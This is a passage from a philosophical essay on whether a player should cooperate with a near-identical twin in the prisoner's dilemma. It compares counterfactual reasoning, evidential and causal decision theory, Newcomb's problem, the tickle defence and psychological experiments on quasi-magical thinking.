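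Even a player who accepted the mirror argument would earn more by cooperating only if at least seven of the other nineteen players mirrored her choice. Suppose that *k* of them would do whatever she did, *m* would cooperate regardless, and the rest would defect. She would earn 3*k* + 3*m* by cooperating and 19 + 4*m* by defecting, so she would do better by cooperating only if 3*k* was greater than 19 + *m*. If two or more players were going to cooperate regardless, she would need more than seven to mirror her.

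### Two clocks

Suppose Alice's twin is certain to match her choice. It still does not follow that if she chose differently, he would too.

Suppose you set a kitchen clock and a bedroom clock to the same time at noon, and both keep good time. At three o'clock, you can tell what the bedroom clock shows by looking at the kitchen clock. But if you push the kitchen clock's hands forward to four, the bedroom clock will still show three.

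In a sense, the clocks had to agree, given how you set them and how they work. But this holds only as long as nothing interferes with either clock, and pushing the hands is an interference. If the clocks had to agree under all circumstances, moving one would have to move the other. So whether "we must match" implies "if I chose otherwise, so would he" depends on whether "must" means under all circumstances or only without interference.

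Hofstadter has a similar example, in which you have a pile of envelopes containing other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. You are about to seal your own answer, 49, when you notice a mistake and change it to 39. You now expect the other envelopes to contain 39 instead of 49, but you don't imagine that the answers inside them have changed. He says we should think about cooperating and defecting in the same way, which is a good response to the charge that he believes in magic.

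But when you correct a mistake, you learn about the other envelopes only because you learn something about arithmetic. If you wrote 49 as a joke, you would have no reason to think anybody else had. A player who cooperates because she would like the other envelopes to contain a C seems closer to the joker than to the person correcting a mistake. Hofstadter answers that a superrational player has to reason her way to an act rather than simply pick one. That may be so, but it brings back the question of which act reason recommends.

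### Lewis and Horgan on backtracking

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed a theory of counterfactuals on which "if A were the case, B would be" is true if B holds in those situations where A holds that are most similar to the actual one. It isn't always obvious which situations those are. Bonanno quotes a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because the bridge is more likely to be on fire than all his level-headed friends are to have gone crazy at once.

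The son is using a backtracking counterfactual, because he infers that if his friends were jumping, something earlier would have been different too. Lewis accepted that people sometimes talk this way, but he thought we normally keep the past as it was until shortly before the change we are imagining. On his reading, we imagine Alice choosing differently while everything that formed the twins stays the same. Bob's choice also stays the same, because nothing in Alice's room affects him. Causal decision theorists usually rely on counterfactuals that keep the past fixed in this way.

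Terence Horgan defended backtracking in a 1981 paper on Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or together with $1,000 in plain view. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if he expected you to take it alone, and nothing if he didn't. Horgan argued that similarity is vague enough to allow two readings of "if I took both boxes". We can hold the contents of the closed box fixed, as Lewis would, or hold the predictor's accuracy fixed and let the contents vary. Horgan thought the second reading was the right one for making the decision, because you are confident that the predictor will turn out to have been right. By the same reasoning, Alice would hold fixed that she and Bob match, and so compare 2 with 1.

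The clock example seems to count against this reasoning. It would be foolish to push the hands of the kitchen clock to make the bedroom clock show four, even though there is a backtracking sense in which one would show four if the other did. Horgan's side has a good reply. When you push the hands, you interfere from outside, and you know that nobody is doing the same in the bedroom. Alice's deliberation, by contrast, is part of what she shares with Bob, so if a new thought leads her to change her mind, he has probably had it too.

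This reply shows that Alice should expect a match even if she changes her mind, but it doesn't refute Lewis's reading, because we can still imagine a tiny difference in Alice's brain, with no counterpart in Bob's, that leads her to choose differently. The two readings answer different questions, and people who agree about everything that will happen in both rooms can still disagree about which question Alice should ask.

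Using indicative conditionals instead of counterfactuals doesn't settle whether one choice depends on the other. The philosopher Keith DeRose argues that we deliberate with indicatives, such as "if I leave the office at four, I won't be stuck in traffic". A counterfactual suggests that we have already more or less ruled the option out. The indicative "if Alice cooperates, Bob will" sounds true of twins, which may seem to support the mirror argument. But "if I push the kitchen clock's hands to four, the bedroom clock will show four" is also indicative, and it's false. We still have to decide whether choosing is more like pushing the hands or reading the clock.

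### What Alice may believe about Bob

Bonanno judges whether Alice's choice is rational by her beliefs. He illustrates why with two taps whose labels have been switched. A person who wants hot water and turns the tap marked "hot" gets cold water, but she hasn't chosen irrationally. Similarly, if Alice believes that Bob will match her, cooperating is optimal given her beliefs, so anyone who calls it irrational has to find something wrong with the belief.

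Bonanno builds a small model to show that the belief is at least coherent. The model has only two states: both players cooperate, or both defect. Alice is in the first state and knows it. To work out what would happen if she defected, she considers the closest state in which she does, which can only be the one where Bob defects too. This is consistent with the usual principles of belief revision, because they require logical coherence but don't determine what Alice should believe about Bob. The result is fairly modest, since the model leaves out the states in which one player cooperates and the other defects.

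The belief does violate an independence condition, which requires Alice to regard the same choices by Bob as possible whichever act she imagines herself performing. Game theorists often build this condition into their definition of rationality without saying so. Robert Aumann, for example, tests each alternative act against the beliefs a player already has about her opponent. If Alice cooperates and expects Bob to cooperate, she fails this test because she expects to get 2 and would expect 3 from defecting.

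Oliver Board's definition, which Bonanno also discusses, uses what Alice believes would happen if she acted differently. Board showed that his definition agrees with Aumann's exactly when the independence condition holds. Without the condition, Alice can rationally cooperate because she believes that Bob would defect if she defected. This is so even if her belief is false and Bob would have cooperated either way, in which case defecting would have earned her 1 more.

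Bonanno concludes that the belief may be farfetched but isn't necessarily irrational. This counts against the claim that cooperating with a twin must involve a logical mistake. But it is much weaker than Hofstadter's conclusion, because Bonanno's standard also permits Alice to think that Bob's choice is independent of hers, and then to defect. Camping's followers can meet the same standard, so meeting it doesn't tell us much about whether a belief is sensible.

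### Kinds of likeness

In *Symmetry Arguments for Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999), Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green examined what it means to call the players identical. As Bonanno reports, they added a relation of causal possibility to the usual models of games. One state is causally possible relative to a second if everything that happens in the first is consistent with the laws of nature that hold in the second. This lets them separate what a player believes is possible from what the laws of nature allow. For example, Alice may be certain that she and Bob will choose alike even though no law of nature rules out a mismatch.

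Bicchieri and Green then ask whether the laws could require the twins to match without either twin's act causing the other's. They suggest that this is possible, and compare it to the quantum phenomenon that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen described. Physicists can prepare two particles together, measure them far apart and find that the results are correlated, although no one can use the particles to send a signal from one place to the other. Bicchieri and Green conclude that the players' identity may have a coherent, though controversial, interpretation in terms of laws.

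One weakness of the comparison is that experimenters can't decide what result their particle will give, while Alice is supposed to be able to decide what she does. If experimenters could decide, they could send messages by controlling the distant result. Similarly, if Alice settled her choice by tossing a coin, and a law made Bob match her every time, his act would reveal how her coin had landed. It would then be hard to maintain that she had no influence on him.

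Wolfgang Spohn suggests a less exotic link. His players believe that something earlier may have shaped both their decisions, not that their acts cause each other. In what he calls a dependency equilibrium, they choose in light of how their acts may be correlated. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one example.

Bonanno points out that game theorists readily accept such beliefs about other people. Aumann gives the example of a player who knows that two others went to the same business school but doesn't know what it teaches. She can expect them to act alike without being able to guess what they will do. Bonanno sees no compelling reason to forbid Alice the same kind of belief about herself and Bob. That seems right, but a common cause, which the two clocks also had, supports only the backtracking counterfactual.

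Sometimes one player's choice really would change in response to the other's. Bonanno imagines a computer opponent programmed to receive Alice's choice and copy it. Halpern (2014) discusses "translucent" players, who believe that others may be able to detect a change of strategy. If Alice switched to defecting, for example, Bob might sense her guilt. In both cases the other player responds to information about Alice's choice, so the two players don't have to be alike.

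The table shows how these links compare on Lewis's reading, which holds the past fixed:

| Link between Alice and Bob | Is her choice evidence about his? | If she had chosen otherwise, would he have? |
|---|---|---|
| They face the same payoffs | Not without further assumptions | No |
| They had a similar upbringing | To some extent | No |
| Both find the one rational act | Yes | No, he would still do what is rational |
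| They run the same program on separate machines | Yes | No, if only her machine departs from it |
| He can detect her choice and respond | Yes | Yes, if he responds by matching |
| A law of nature rules out a mismatch | Yes | Yes, if the law still holds |

Copies of a program are the most difficult case. If we imagine a fault in Alice's machine, Bob's output stays the same, but if we imagine that the program had been different, both outputs change. Functional decision theorists think that Alice should imagine the program being different.

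### Superrationality in other possible worlds

In *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (2017), Ghislain Fourny tries to state Hofstadter's idea formally. He defines a superrational outcome as the one with the highest payoff among those in which all players choose the same strategy. He relates this to an assumption that Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass call common counterfactual belief of rationality. Under this assumption, the players are rational and believe that the others are, and they would still believe this if they had chosen differently themselves. The assumption doesn't require that the others' acts would stay the same.

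Without knowing how Bob would respond, Alice can rule out an act only if the best she could get from it is worse than the worst she could get from another. Fourny gives this example of a symmetric game, showing only the row player's payoffs:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Play B | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Play C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

C yields at most 3, while B yields at least 4, so both players rule out C. Without C, B yields at most 7 and A yields at least 8, so they rule out B too. This method rules out nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating can yield 2 and defecting can yield as little as 1, so either act might be better, depending on how Bob would respond.

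Fourny proves that superrational outcomes always survive this elimination and give each player at least what she could guarantee herself whatever the others did. But mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also meets both conditions, because each player gets 1, which is exactly what defecting guarantees. So his theorem shows that superrational play is compatible with common counterfactual belief of rationality, but not that this belief leads players to cooperate.

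A stronger assumption does lead the players to mutual cooperation. Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) describes players who are rational, and who predict each other correctly, in every possible world. His method solves the prisoner's dilemma in two rounds of elimination. The first round removes the mismatched outcomes, because the lone cooperator gets 0 and could have guaranteed 1 by defecting. Only the two matching outcomes are left, so cooperating now guarantees 2, and the second round removes mutual defection because it pays only 1.

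The second round works because Alice assumes that if she had cooperated, Bob would have predicted it and cooperated too. Fourny states this assumption openly and attributes the dependence to shared reasoning rather than telepathy. He also says that the players only have to believe that they predict each other correctly, whether or not they do. Belief is enough if both players hold it. If only Alice does, she will still cooperate, and will get 0 if Bob defects.

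## Whether correlation without causal influence is a reason to act

A defender of the mirror argument could try to avoid counterfactuals. Alice would grant that Bob's choice wouldn't have changed if hers had, but point out that if she cooperates, he very probably will too. Her choice would then be evidence about his without affecting it. In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb, and philosophers have argued ever since over whether such evidence is a reason to act.

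### Newcomb's problem

Horgan discussed Nozick's puzzle, in which you may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million only if a very reliable predictor expected you to leave the $1,000.

| | He expected you to take one box | He expected you to take both |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

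In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes strictly dominates taking one, because it pays $1,000 more whether or not the opaque box contains the million. But nearly everyone who takes one box gets $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both gets only $1,000. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) explains that Nozick used the problem to show that the principle of performing the dominant act can conflict with the principle of maximising expected utility, though the two usually agree. Nozick favoured taking both boxes.

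Whether the principles really conflict depends on how we calculate expected utility. Evidential decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), weight each payoff by the probability of the circumstances given the act. If the circumstances are S₁ or S₂, the value of an act A is

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂)

where P(S₁ | A) is the probability of S₁ given that one does A, and u(A, S₁) is the payoff from doing A when S₁ holds. Causal decision theorists instead use the probability that S₁ would hold if one did A. When the act has no effect on the circumstances, this is just the probability of S₁, so the formula becomes

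U(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂)

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. The evidential value of taking one box is 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. The evidential value of taking both is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. The causal formula uses the same probability that the million is there for both acts, so taking both is worth $1,000 more.

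The philosopher Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, says informally that a causal decision theorist does whatever she thinks will most effectively bring about what she wants, while an evidential decision theorist does whatever is the best evidence of it.

### The dilemma under both theories

Let *q* be the probability that Bob matches Alice, whichever act she chooses. If she cooperates, she gets 2 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, so cooperating has an evidential value of 2*q*. If she defects, she gets 1 with probability *q* and 3 otherwise, so defecting has an evidential value of *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. Cooperating is better when 2*q* > 3 − 2*q*, or *q* > 3/4. At 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8.

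The original mirror argument is the case in which *q* is 1. The evidential version also covers cases where Bob isn't certain to match Alice's choice. Under this version, Alice should defect if Bob isn't similar enough to her.

To apply the causal formula, Alice needs the unconditional probability that Bob cooperates. If she thinks she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, this probability is ½ *q* + ½(1 − *q*), which is ½ for any *q*. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting 2. If she becomes more confident that she will cooperate, and Bob is a good match for her, she should also become more confident that Bob will. This raises the value of both acts equally, so defecting is still worth 1 more. A causal decision theorist therefore defects at every value of *q*, including 1.

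The probability *q* is conditional on a player's choice, so it can differ from the overall probability that the players will match. J. H. Sobel, in an objection to treating all such dilemmas alike that Badici discusses, described players who are almost certain to match for unrelated reasons. Suppose Alice is 98% sure that she will defect and 98% sure that Bob will defect whatever she does. The probability of a match is about 96%. But if she cooperates, the probability that Bob does too is only 2%, so the evidential value of cooperating is 0.04, compared with 1.04 for defecting. She should defect under both theories.

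Hofstadter's trial has the same feature. Six of his twenty friends cooperated, so about 56% of the pairs among them matched. If each friend had an independent 30% chance of cooperating, we would expect about 58% of pairs to match. We therefore can't tell from a matching rate alone whether one person's choice is evidence about another's.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner plays the predictor.

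In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000 from a transparent box. A prisoner who leaves the money gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. If both take the $1,000, each gets only that, and if both leave it, each gets $1,000,000. If only one takes it, he gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each prisoner can therefore take $1,000 and may also get $1,000,000, but nothing he does now will affect whether he gets the million. The same is true of the player in Newcomb's problem. The difference is that a prisoner gets the million if the other prisoner leaves the $1,000, whereas Newcomb's player gets it if the predictor expects him to leave the $1,000.

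Lewis removes this difference in stages. He says the prediction needn't come before the choice, provided that the choice can't affect it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could be used to make one. That process might be to build a replica of the player, give it the same choice and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of beads on an abacus, and it could be a rather poor guide to what the player will do. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

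The replica needs to be only slightly more reliable than chance for the evidential theory to favour leaving the thousand. Lewis measures its reliability as the average of two probabilities, that it chooses as the player does if he takes the thousand and that it does so if he leaves it. If *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, this average must be above (1 + *r*)/2, which is 0.5005 when value is proportional to money. In the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player can take 1 or give the other player 2, so *r* is ½ and the threshold is 3/4, as before.

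Lewis concludes that people who cooperate with a twin and people who take one box hold the same view, and he disagrees with it. He would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was, and he would defect however certain he was that the two prisoners would choose alike. The link between the two problems also let him answer people who thought Newcomb's problem too fanciful to deserve attention, since prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

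Not all versions of Newcomb's problem bring evidential and causal decision theory into conflict. In Badici's example, the smaller prize is $1,000 and the larger one is $1,100, so evidential decision theory favours taking one box only if the predictor is more than about 95% reliable. Lewis also counted cases without a conflict as versions of Newcomb's problem, although they present no puzzle.

### Bermúdez's denial

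José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that Lewis was wrong to identify the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem, because the condition that makes a situation a Newcomb problem stops it from being a prisoner's dilemma. As Badici sets out the argument, the dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if the players are highly confident that they are similar enough to simulate each other. But players who are that confident can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently. Bermúdez thinks that someone who regards two of the four outcomes as practically impossible can't believe she is in a prisoner's dilemma.

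Badici replies that Lewis never required so much confidence. If two of Lewis's prisoners think they have a 51% chance of matching, they are already over his threshold, even though they give the mismatched outcomes a probability of 49%. The threshold is higher with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but even when *q* is 0.8, the players should expect to differ one time in five. Céspedes also sides with Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas* (2013).

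Bermúdez's argument has trouble with perfect twins as well. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a game can have only one live outcome and still be a prisoner's dilemma. The same point counts against Binmore's demand for independence.

In 2015 Bermúdez added an argument based on the difference between decision theory and game theory. In a parametric choice, the environment fixes everything except the agent's own act. In a strategic choice, at least two players must each consider what the others will rationally do. He classes the prisoner's dilemma as strategic and Newcomb's problem as parametric, because the predictor more or less knows what the player will do, doesn't really choose, and has no preferences among the outcomes.

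Badici answers that being reliable isn't the same as knowing, that the predictor could have predicted differently, and that anyone playing a prediction game must prefer to be right. The last answer is rather strained, because Lewis had already allowed a machine to fill the boxes, and a machine doesn't have to prefer anything. But Lewis's argument doesn't depend on the predictor being a player. It concerns the problem each prisoner faces. Once Alice has used everything she knows about Bob's reasoning to estimate how likely he is to match her, she faces the same kind of calculation as someone facing the two boxes.

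Even if Bermúdez were right, Alice would still have to decide. Neither side could use arguments from Newcomb's problem, but the two formulas would still give different answers about the twins.

### Good news and good effects

Weirich (2015), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of Ahmed's book of the same name, describes the disagreement in terms of two things an agent might want from an act, that it be efficacious (have good effects) or that it be auspicious (be good news). The two usually go together, because if an act has good effects, it is good news that one will perform it. But an act can be auspicious without being efficacious when it is good news about something it doesn't affect.

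Causal decision theorists say Alice's choice is correlated with her twin's but doesn't influence it. In *Causal decision theory*, Joyce (2016) applies the usual dominance argument to such a twin. Cooperating can't make Alice's twin cooperate if he was going to defect. It can only make her more confident that he was going to cooperate anyway, and it lowers her payoff by 1.

Critics use cases from medicine to argue that correlation without causal influence is not a reason to act. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that a gene causes both cancer and smoking. Let smoking be worth 1 to you and cancer −100, and suppose that 20% of smokers get cancer but only 5% of non-smokers do. The evidential value of smoking seems to be 1 − 20, or −19, and the value of not smoking is −5, so the evidential theory apparently tells you not to smoke. But you already have the gene or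 you don't, and refraining won't protect you.

In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that almost everyone rejects the advice to give up smoking when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Far fewer people are sure what to do in Newcomb's problem, which is why causal decision theorists like the medical example. They think Alice is in the same position as the smoker. Her upbringing or program corresponds to the gene, her defecting to smoking, and Bob's defecting to cancer. If it would be foolish to give up smoking to get good news about your genes, it seems equally foolish to cooperate to get good news about Bob.

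### Whether dominance settles the matter

An evidential decision theorist can reply that the payoff table doesn't show how likely each cell is. On this view, the extra 1 that Alice gets in each column by defecting therefore matters only if she is no more likely to be in a bad column when she defects than when she cooperates.

Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the circumstances are in some sense independent of the act. For example, a student who doesn't enjoy studying would rather not have studied, whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it. By dominance, she shouldn't study. This argument is bad because studying makes her more likely to pass.

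Wolpert and Benford (2013), in *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox*, argue that the recommendations to take one box and to take both assume different probabilistic structures linking the choice and the prediction. In their view, the paradox disappears once we notice that the story allows both interpretations.

Causal decision theorists agree that dominance needs independence, but they think the independence must be causal. The student can't use dominance because studying causes her to pass, whereas Alice can use it because her choice doesn't cause Bob's. Even if we state explicitly that Bob will match Alice nine times in ten and that neither influences the other, people will still disagree about what she should do. The evidential reply shows that the table alone doesn't refute the cooperator, but it doesn't show that probabilistic dependence is as good a reason for rejecting dominance as causal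 dependence.

### Why the cooperators are richer

Evidential decision theorists can also point to the results. Imagine 100 pairs of twins whose choices match 90% of the time. In 45 pairs both cooperate, in 45 both defect, and in ten they differ. The payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperated | Twin defected | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 2 (90 people) | 0 (10 people) | 1.8 |
| Defectors | 3 (10 people) | 1 (90 people) | 1.2 |

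Cooperators are predictably richer on average. *Newcomb University* quotes Ahmed as saying that taking one box in Newcomb's problem will enrich us as surely as water will wet us. Opponents of causal decision theorists ask why they aren't rich if they are so clever.

They can answer by comparing people whose twins made the same choice. Whether the twins cooperated or defected, the defectors got 1 more than the cooperators. The cooperators have the higher average only because 90% of them had a cooperating twin, compared with 10% of the defectors. They were luckier in their twins, but each would have got 1 more by defecting.

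In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied to people who take one box that those who take both never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million there when they chose. The riches, he wrote, "were reserved for the irrational". He suggested saying that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, so that nobody would think the irrational choice caused the reward.

Lewis wanted both sides to accept that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whichever theory of rationality is right. He concluded, with regret, that evidential decision theorists don't have to accept this. To show why, he imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million only for people he expects to act irrationally by the evidential theory's standards.

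- If taking one box is the irrational choice, he leaves the million for people he expects to take one box. Taking one box then becomes strong evidence of a million, so the evidential theory recommends it and it isn't irrational.
- If taking both boxes is the irrational choice, taking both becomes strong evidence of a million, and the same thing happens.
- If neither is irrational because the two are equally good, he never leaves a million. But taking both is then better by $1,000, so they aren't equally good.

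No predictor can openly reward players for acting against the evidential theory, because a player who knows that one act goes with great riches has, on that theory, all the reason she needs to choose it. Followers of the evidential theory can therefore end up poor only by surprise, whereas followers of the causal theory can end up poor in ways they foresee. Lewis considers the objection that a player could already be certain that she will act rationally, and replies that such a player has stopped deliberating.

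He called the result a standoff, which seems fair. Average wealth among people who perform an act is a good measure of what the act is evidence for, but a poor measure of what it adds to the opportunities a person already has. Knowing how wealthy cooperators are does not settle which of these matters.

The later paper *Riches and Rationality* presents a dialogue meant to break the deadlock between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe complains that comparing their winnings is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her, and reminds her of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. An evidential decision theorist like Erica takes both boxes if she can see the million, because leaving the thousand behind would give her no further good news. A predictor who knows this leaves the million out. People who would have left the thousand do better than Erica,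 and she too has to say that they had more money in front of them.

In the twin case, the equivalent is to let Alice see Bob's choice before she chooses. Under both theories, she should then defect. If he cooperated, she can be glad, and she gets a payoff of 3.

Ahmed attacks Chloe's complaint, which he calls the opportunity defence. He compares it to Harry Frankfurt's well-known cases in the debate about free will. In these cases, someone stands ready to interfere if an agent shows any sign of choosing otherwise, but she chooses as he wants, so he never steps in. Many philosophers say that she had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't consistently use the opportunity defence. His argument doesn't affect causal decision theorists who don't accept that view of Frankfurt's cases.

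### Introspection and the smoker's urge

Evidential decision theorists answer the medical cases differently. They usually say their theory doesn't imply that you should give up smoking, because you have information about yourself that the statistics don't include.

The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to do it. Suppose 40% of people who feel the urge have the gene, both among those who give in and among those who resist. Once you notice the urge, you should think there is a 40% chance that you have the gene, and neither smoking nor abstaining gives you a reason to revise that estimate. Because the urge screens off the act from the gene in this way, smoking is no longer bad news, and according to the evidential theory, you should smoke. Philosophers call this the tickle defence.

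In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed accepts the defence. He looks through medical, economic and psychological examples for a realistic case in which the evidential theory gives plainly bad advice. According to Schwarz, Ahmed rejects most of the supposed Newcomb problems among them and accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma as genuine. In those cases the evidential theory recommends cooperating and the causal theory recommends defecting, and neither answer is obviously wrong.

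This result depends on a difference between the smoker and the twin. The gene affects the smoker's reasoning only by giving her an urge, whereas Alice and Bob, if they run the same program, share every step from their first leaning to their final choice. If Alice notices that she is inclined to cooperate, she can infer that Bob had the same inclination, but she can't yet infer what he chose, because she hasn't taken the remaining steps herself. Her final choice is still evidence about his, however carefully she examines herself beforehand.

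The difference is much smaller if the twins only have similar temperaments. Alice and her brother may both feel inclined to cooperate because they grew up together, and may then each decide for their own reasons. Once Alice has noticed her inclination, she may learn little more about her brother from her final choice. The evidential case for cooperating is therefore strongest for copies and could disappear for people who are only somewhat alike, even if their choices usually match.

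Bas van Fraassen objected to the tickle defence by suggesting a gene that affects whether people carry out an intention to smoke, not whether they want to. Ahmed replies that in that case you can only choose whether to try, and trying isn't evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this reply but is more doubtful about the assumption that rational people know their own desires. An agent can choose the act with the highest expected utility without being able to say what her utilities are, just as she might without knowing any decision theory.

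Ahmed suggests that a smoker who doesn't know her own desires would discover them as she deliberated and became confident that she was going to smoke. Schwarz objects that if she is certain, she has already made up her mind, and if she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news. Schwarz's objection is a problem for the tickle defence, but it helps the evidential case for cooperating with a twin. If it is right, Alice's choice remains evidence about Bob's while she is deciding.

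Ahmed also has an argument that doesn't require full self-knowledge. Suppose you know that smoking is worse news than not smoking, and that if you refrain, it will be for that reason. If you refrained, you would learn only that you are the kind of person who avoids bad news, and nothing about your genes, so smoking can't have been worse news in the first place.

Schwarz tries to construct a case that avoids both of Ahmed's arguments. In his case, the gene produces a desire to smoke so strong that anyone who has it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without it have at most a weak desire to smoke. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that or how strong your own desire is. Since everyone with the gene smokes, refraining would be excellent news, because it would show that you don't have it. According to the evidential theory, you should therefore refrain, although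 you would like to smoke and smoking would do you no harm. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent, but he thinks that if it is, it is a problem for the evidential theory, whether or not such a gene could exist.

A causal decision theorist has a more general reply. Even if the tickle defence works, it leaves out the obvious reason the smoker should smoke, which is that smoking doesn't cause her cancer. She should smoke whether or not she has noticed an urge. If that is why she should smoke, the same reasoning applies to Alice, even though her evidence about Bob survives introspection.

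### Yesterday's choice and an exact double

Schwarz thinks there are realistic Newcomb problems besides prisoner's dilemmas. You only need to believe that something has predicted your choice, and he describes an experiment that might convince you. You take a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter then shows you $10 in a transparent box and an opaque box containing either $1,000 or nothing, with the money going to your favourite charity. She tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill. If you took one box then, she has put $1,000 in the opaque box today, and if you took both, she has left it empty. You have watched her do this with other people, and her forecasts were right.

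Your predictor here is yourself a day ago, who is about as close to a twin as anyone is likely to have. The threshold is only 50.5%, because $10 is a hundredth of $1,000, and Schwarz thinks many people would be more than 80% confident that the experimenter was telling the truth. But nothing you do now can change yesterday's choice, so someone who wants to leave the $10 behind can't say she is doing it to influence her past self. A causal decision theorist would tell her to take it for the charity.

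Leslie (1991) thinks we can make sure that an exact double does something, and not merely get good news about it. He imagines a universe with two halves, in which his double is bound to throw a stone if he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he says, he only needs to throw a stone in the right way in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and admits that it isn't real causation, but maintains that it is just as good for making sure that things get done. He thinks Lewis saw the main points but didn't follow them to this conclusion.

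Leslie's example is persuasive because his double can't fail to match him. But the double's throw equally ensures Leslie's own, and it isn't clear that either of them can use the other. If Leslie finds out that the bird in the other half is still alive, he has to conclude that he didn't throw a stone, rather than that he threw one and it didn't work. The two theories disagree about whether quasi-causing is a kind of control or just a very reliable correlation, so introducing the term doesn't settle which theory is right.

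Huw Price, whose 1992 paper Schwarz cites, argued that if you believe the contents of the opaque box depend evidentially on your choice, you must also believe that they depend on it causally. If he is right, we can't describe Alice's situation as correlation without influence. But most people seem to understand the story about yesterday's choice without concluding that they can change the past.

The debate has become more technical but remains unresolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma, revised in October 2025, notes that logical models have clarified the hidden assumptions on both sides, but that each view still has committed defenders.

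### Magical thinking

Critics sometimes call mirror reasoning magical thinking, because people who use it seem to treat a sign of a good outcome as a way of producing one. Psychologists have found that people do this even when they should know the difference.

George Quattrone and Amos Tversky (1984), in *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies*, asked students to keep an arm in very cold water before and after exercise. Some students had heard that people with healthy hearts can stand the cold for longer after exercising, and others had heard the opposite. The students tended to change their times in whichever direction was supposed to indicate a healthy heart, although keeping an arm in the water for more or less time can't improve anyone's heart. Most denied trying to change their times.

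In a second experiment, students imagined supporting one of two parties in an election. Some read that unaffiliated voters would decide the result, and others that it would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers. A single vote would have mattered equally little in both cases, but the students were more willing to vote when the result depended on people like themselves, as though their own votes could bring out the others. Binmore mocked this reasoning in his story of the soul mates.

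In *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Tversky had Princeton students play a series of games for money against other students. The same prisoner's dilemma came up more than once, and a player sometimes learned the other's choice before making her own and sometimes didn't. Players cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

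A causal decision theorist will find this pattern hard to defend. Many of the players would have defected whichever choice they learned the other player had made, but cooperated when they didn't know the choice. Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking. They claimed only that the players acted as if they could influence a choice someone else had made, not that they believed they could. Of the students who also faced a version of Newcomb's problem with a computer program as the predictor, 65% took one box. Schwarz thinks they may well have believed that the program had predicted their choice, though Ahmed disagrees.

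But we would expect the same pattern from evidential decision theorists who thought they were playing against people like themselves. While Alice doesn't know Bob's choice, her own is evidence about it, so she might cooperate. Once she knows what he chose, her choice no longer gives her any evidence about his, so she defects. Calling this change irrational assumes that evidence without influence is no reason to act. A better criticism is that these players were strangers who probably had little reason to think their choices would match more than 75% of the time.

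People also cooperate for reasons unrelated to either theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real twins cooperate with each other more often than strangers do, but there is no sign that they use the mirror argument to decide. They may cooperate because they care about each other.

We could explain perfectly why people cooperate and still not know whether they should. If most students made the same mistake in long division, it would still be a mistake, and we would find that out by checking the arithmetic. Similarly, a person could accept the evidential theory because she was prone to magical thinking, and the theory could still be correct. Most players defected even when they didn't know the other player's choice, but this doesn't support the causal theory either. Some may have defected because they accepted the dominance argument, and others because they didn't trust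 the other player.

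## Whether an agent whose choice is predictable can still choose

Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about what Alice should do, but both assume that she has something to decide. Binmore thinks she can't have anything to decide if someone is certain to have predicted her choice correctly. He objects that the situation is impossible, not that people who take one box reason badly about it.

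### Binmore's three requirements

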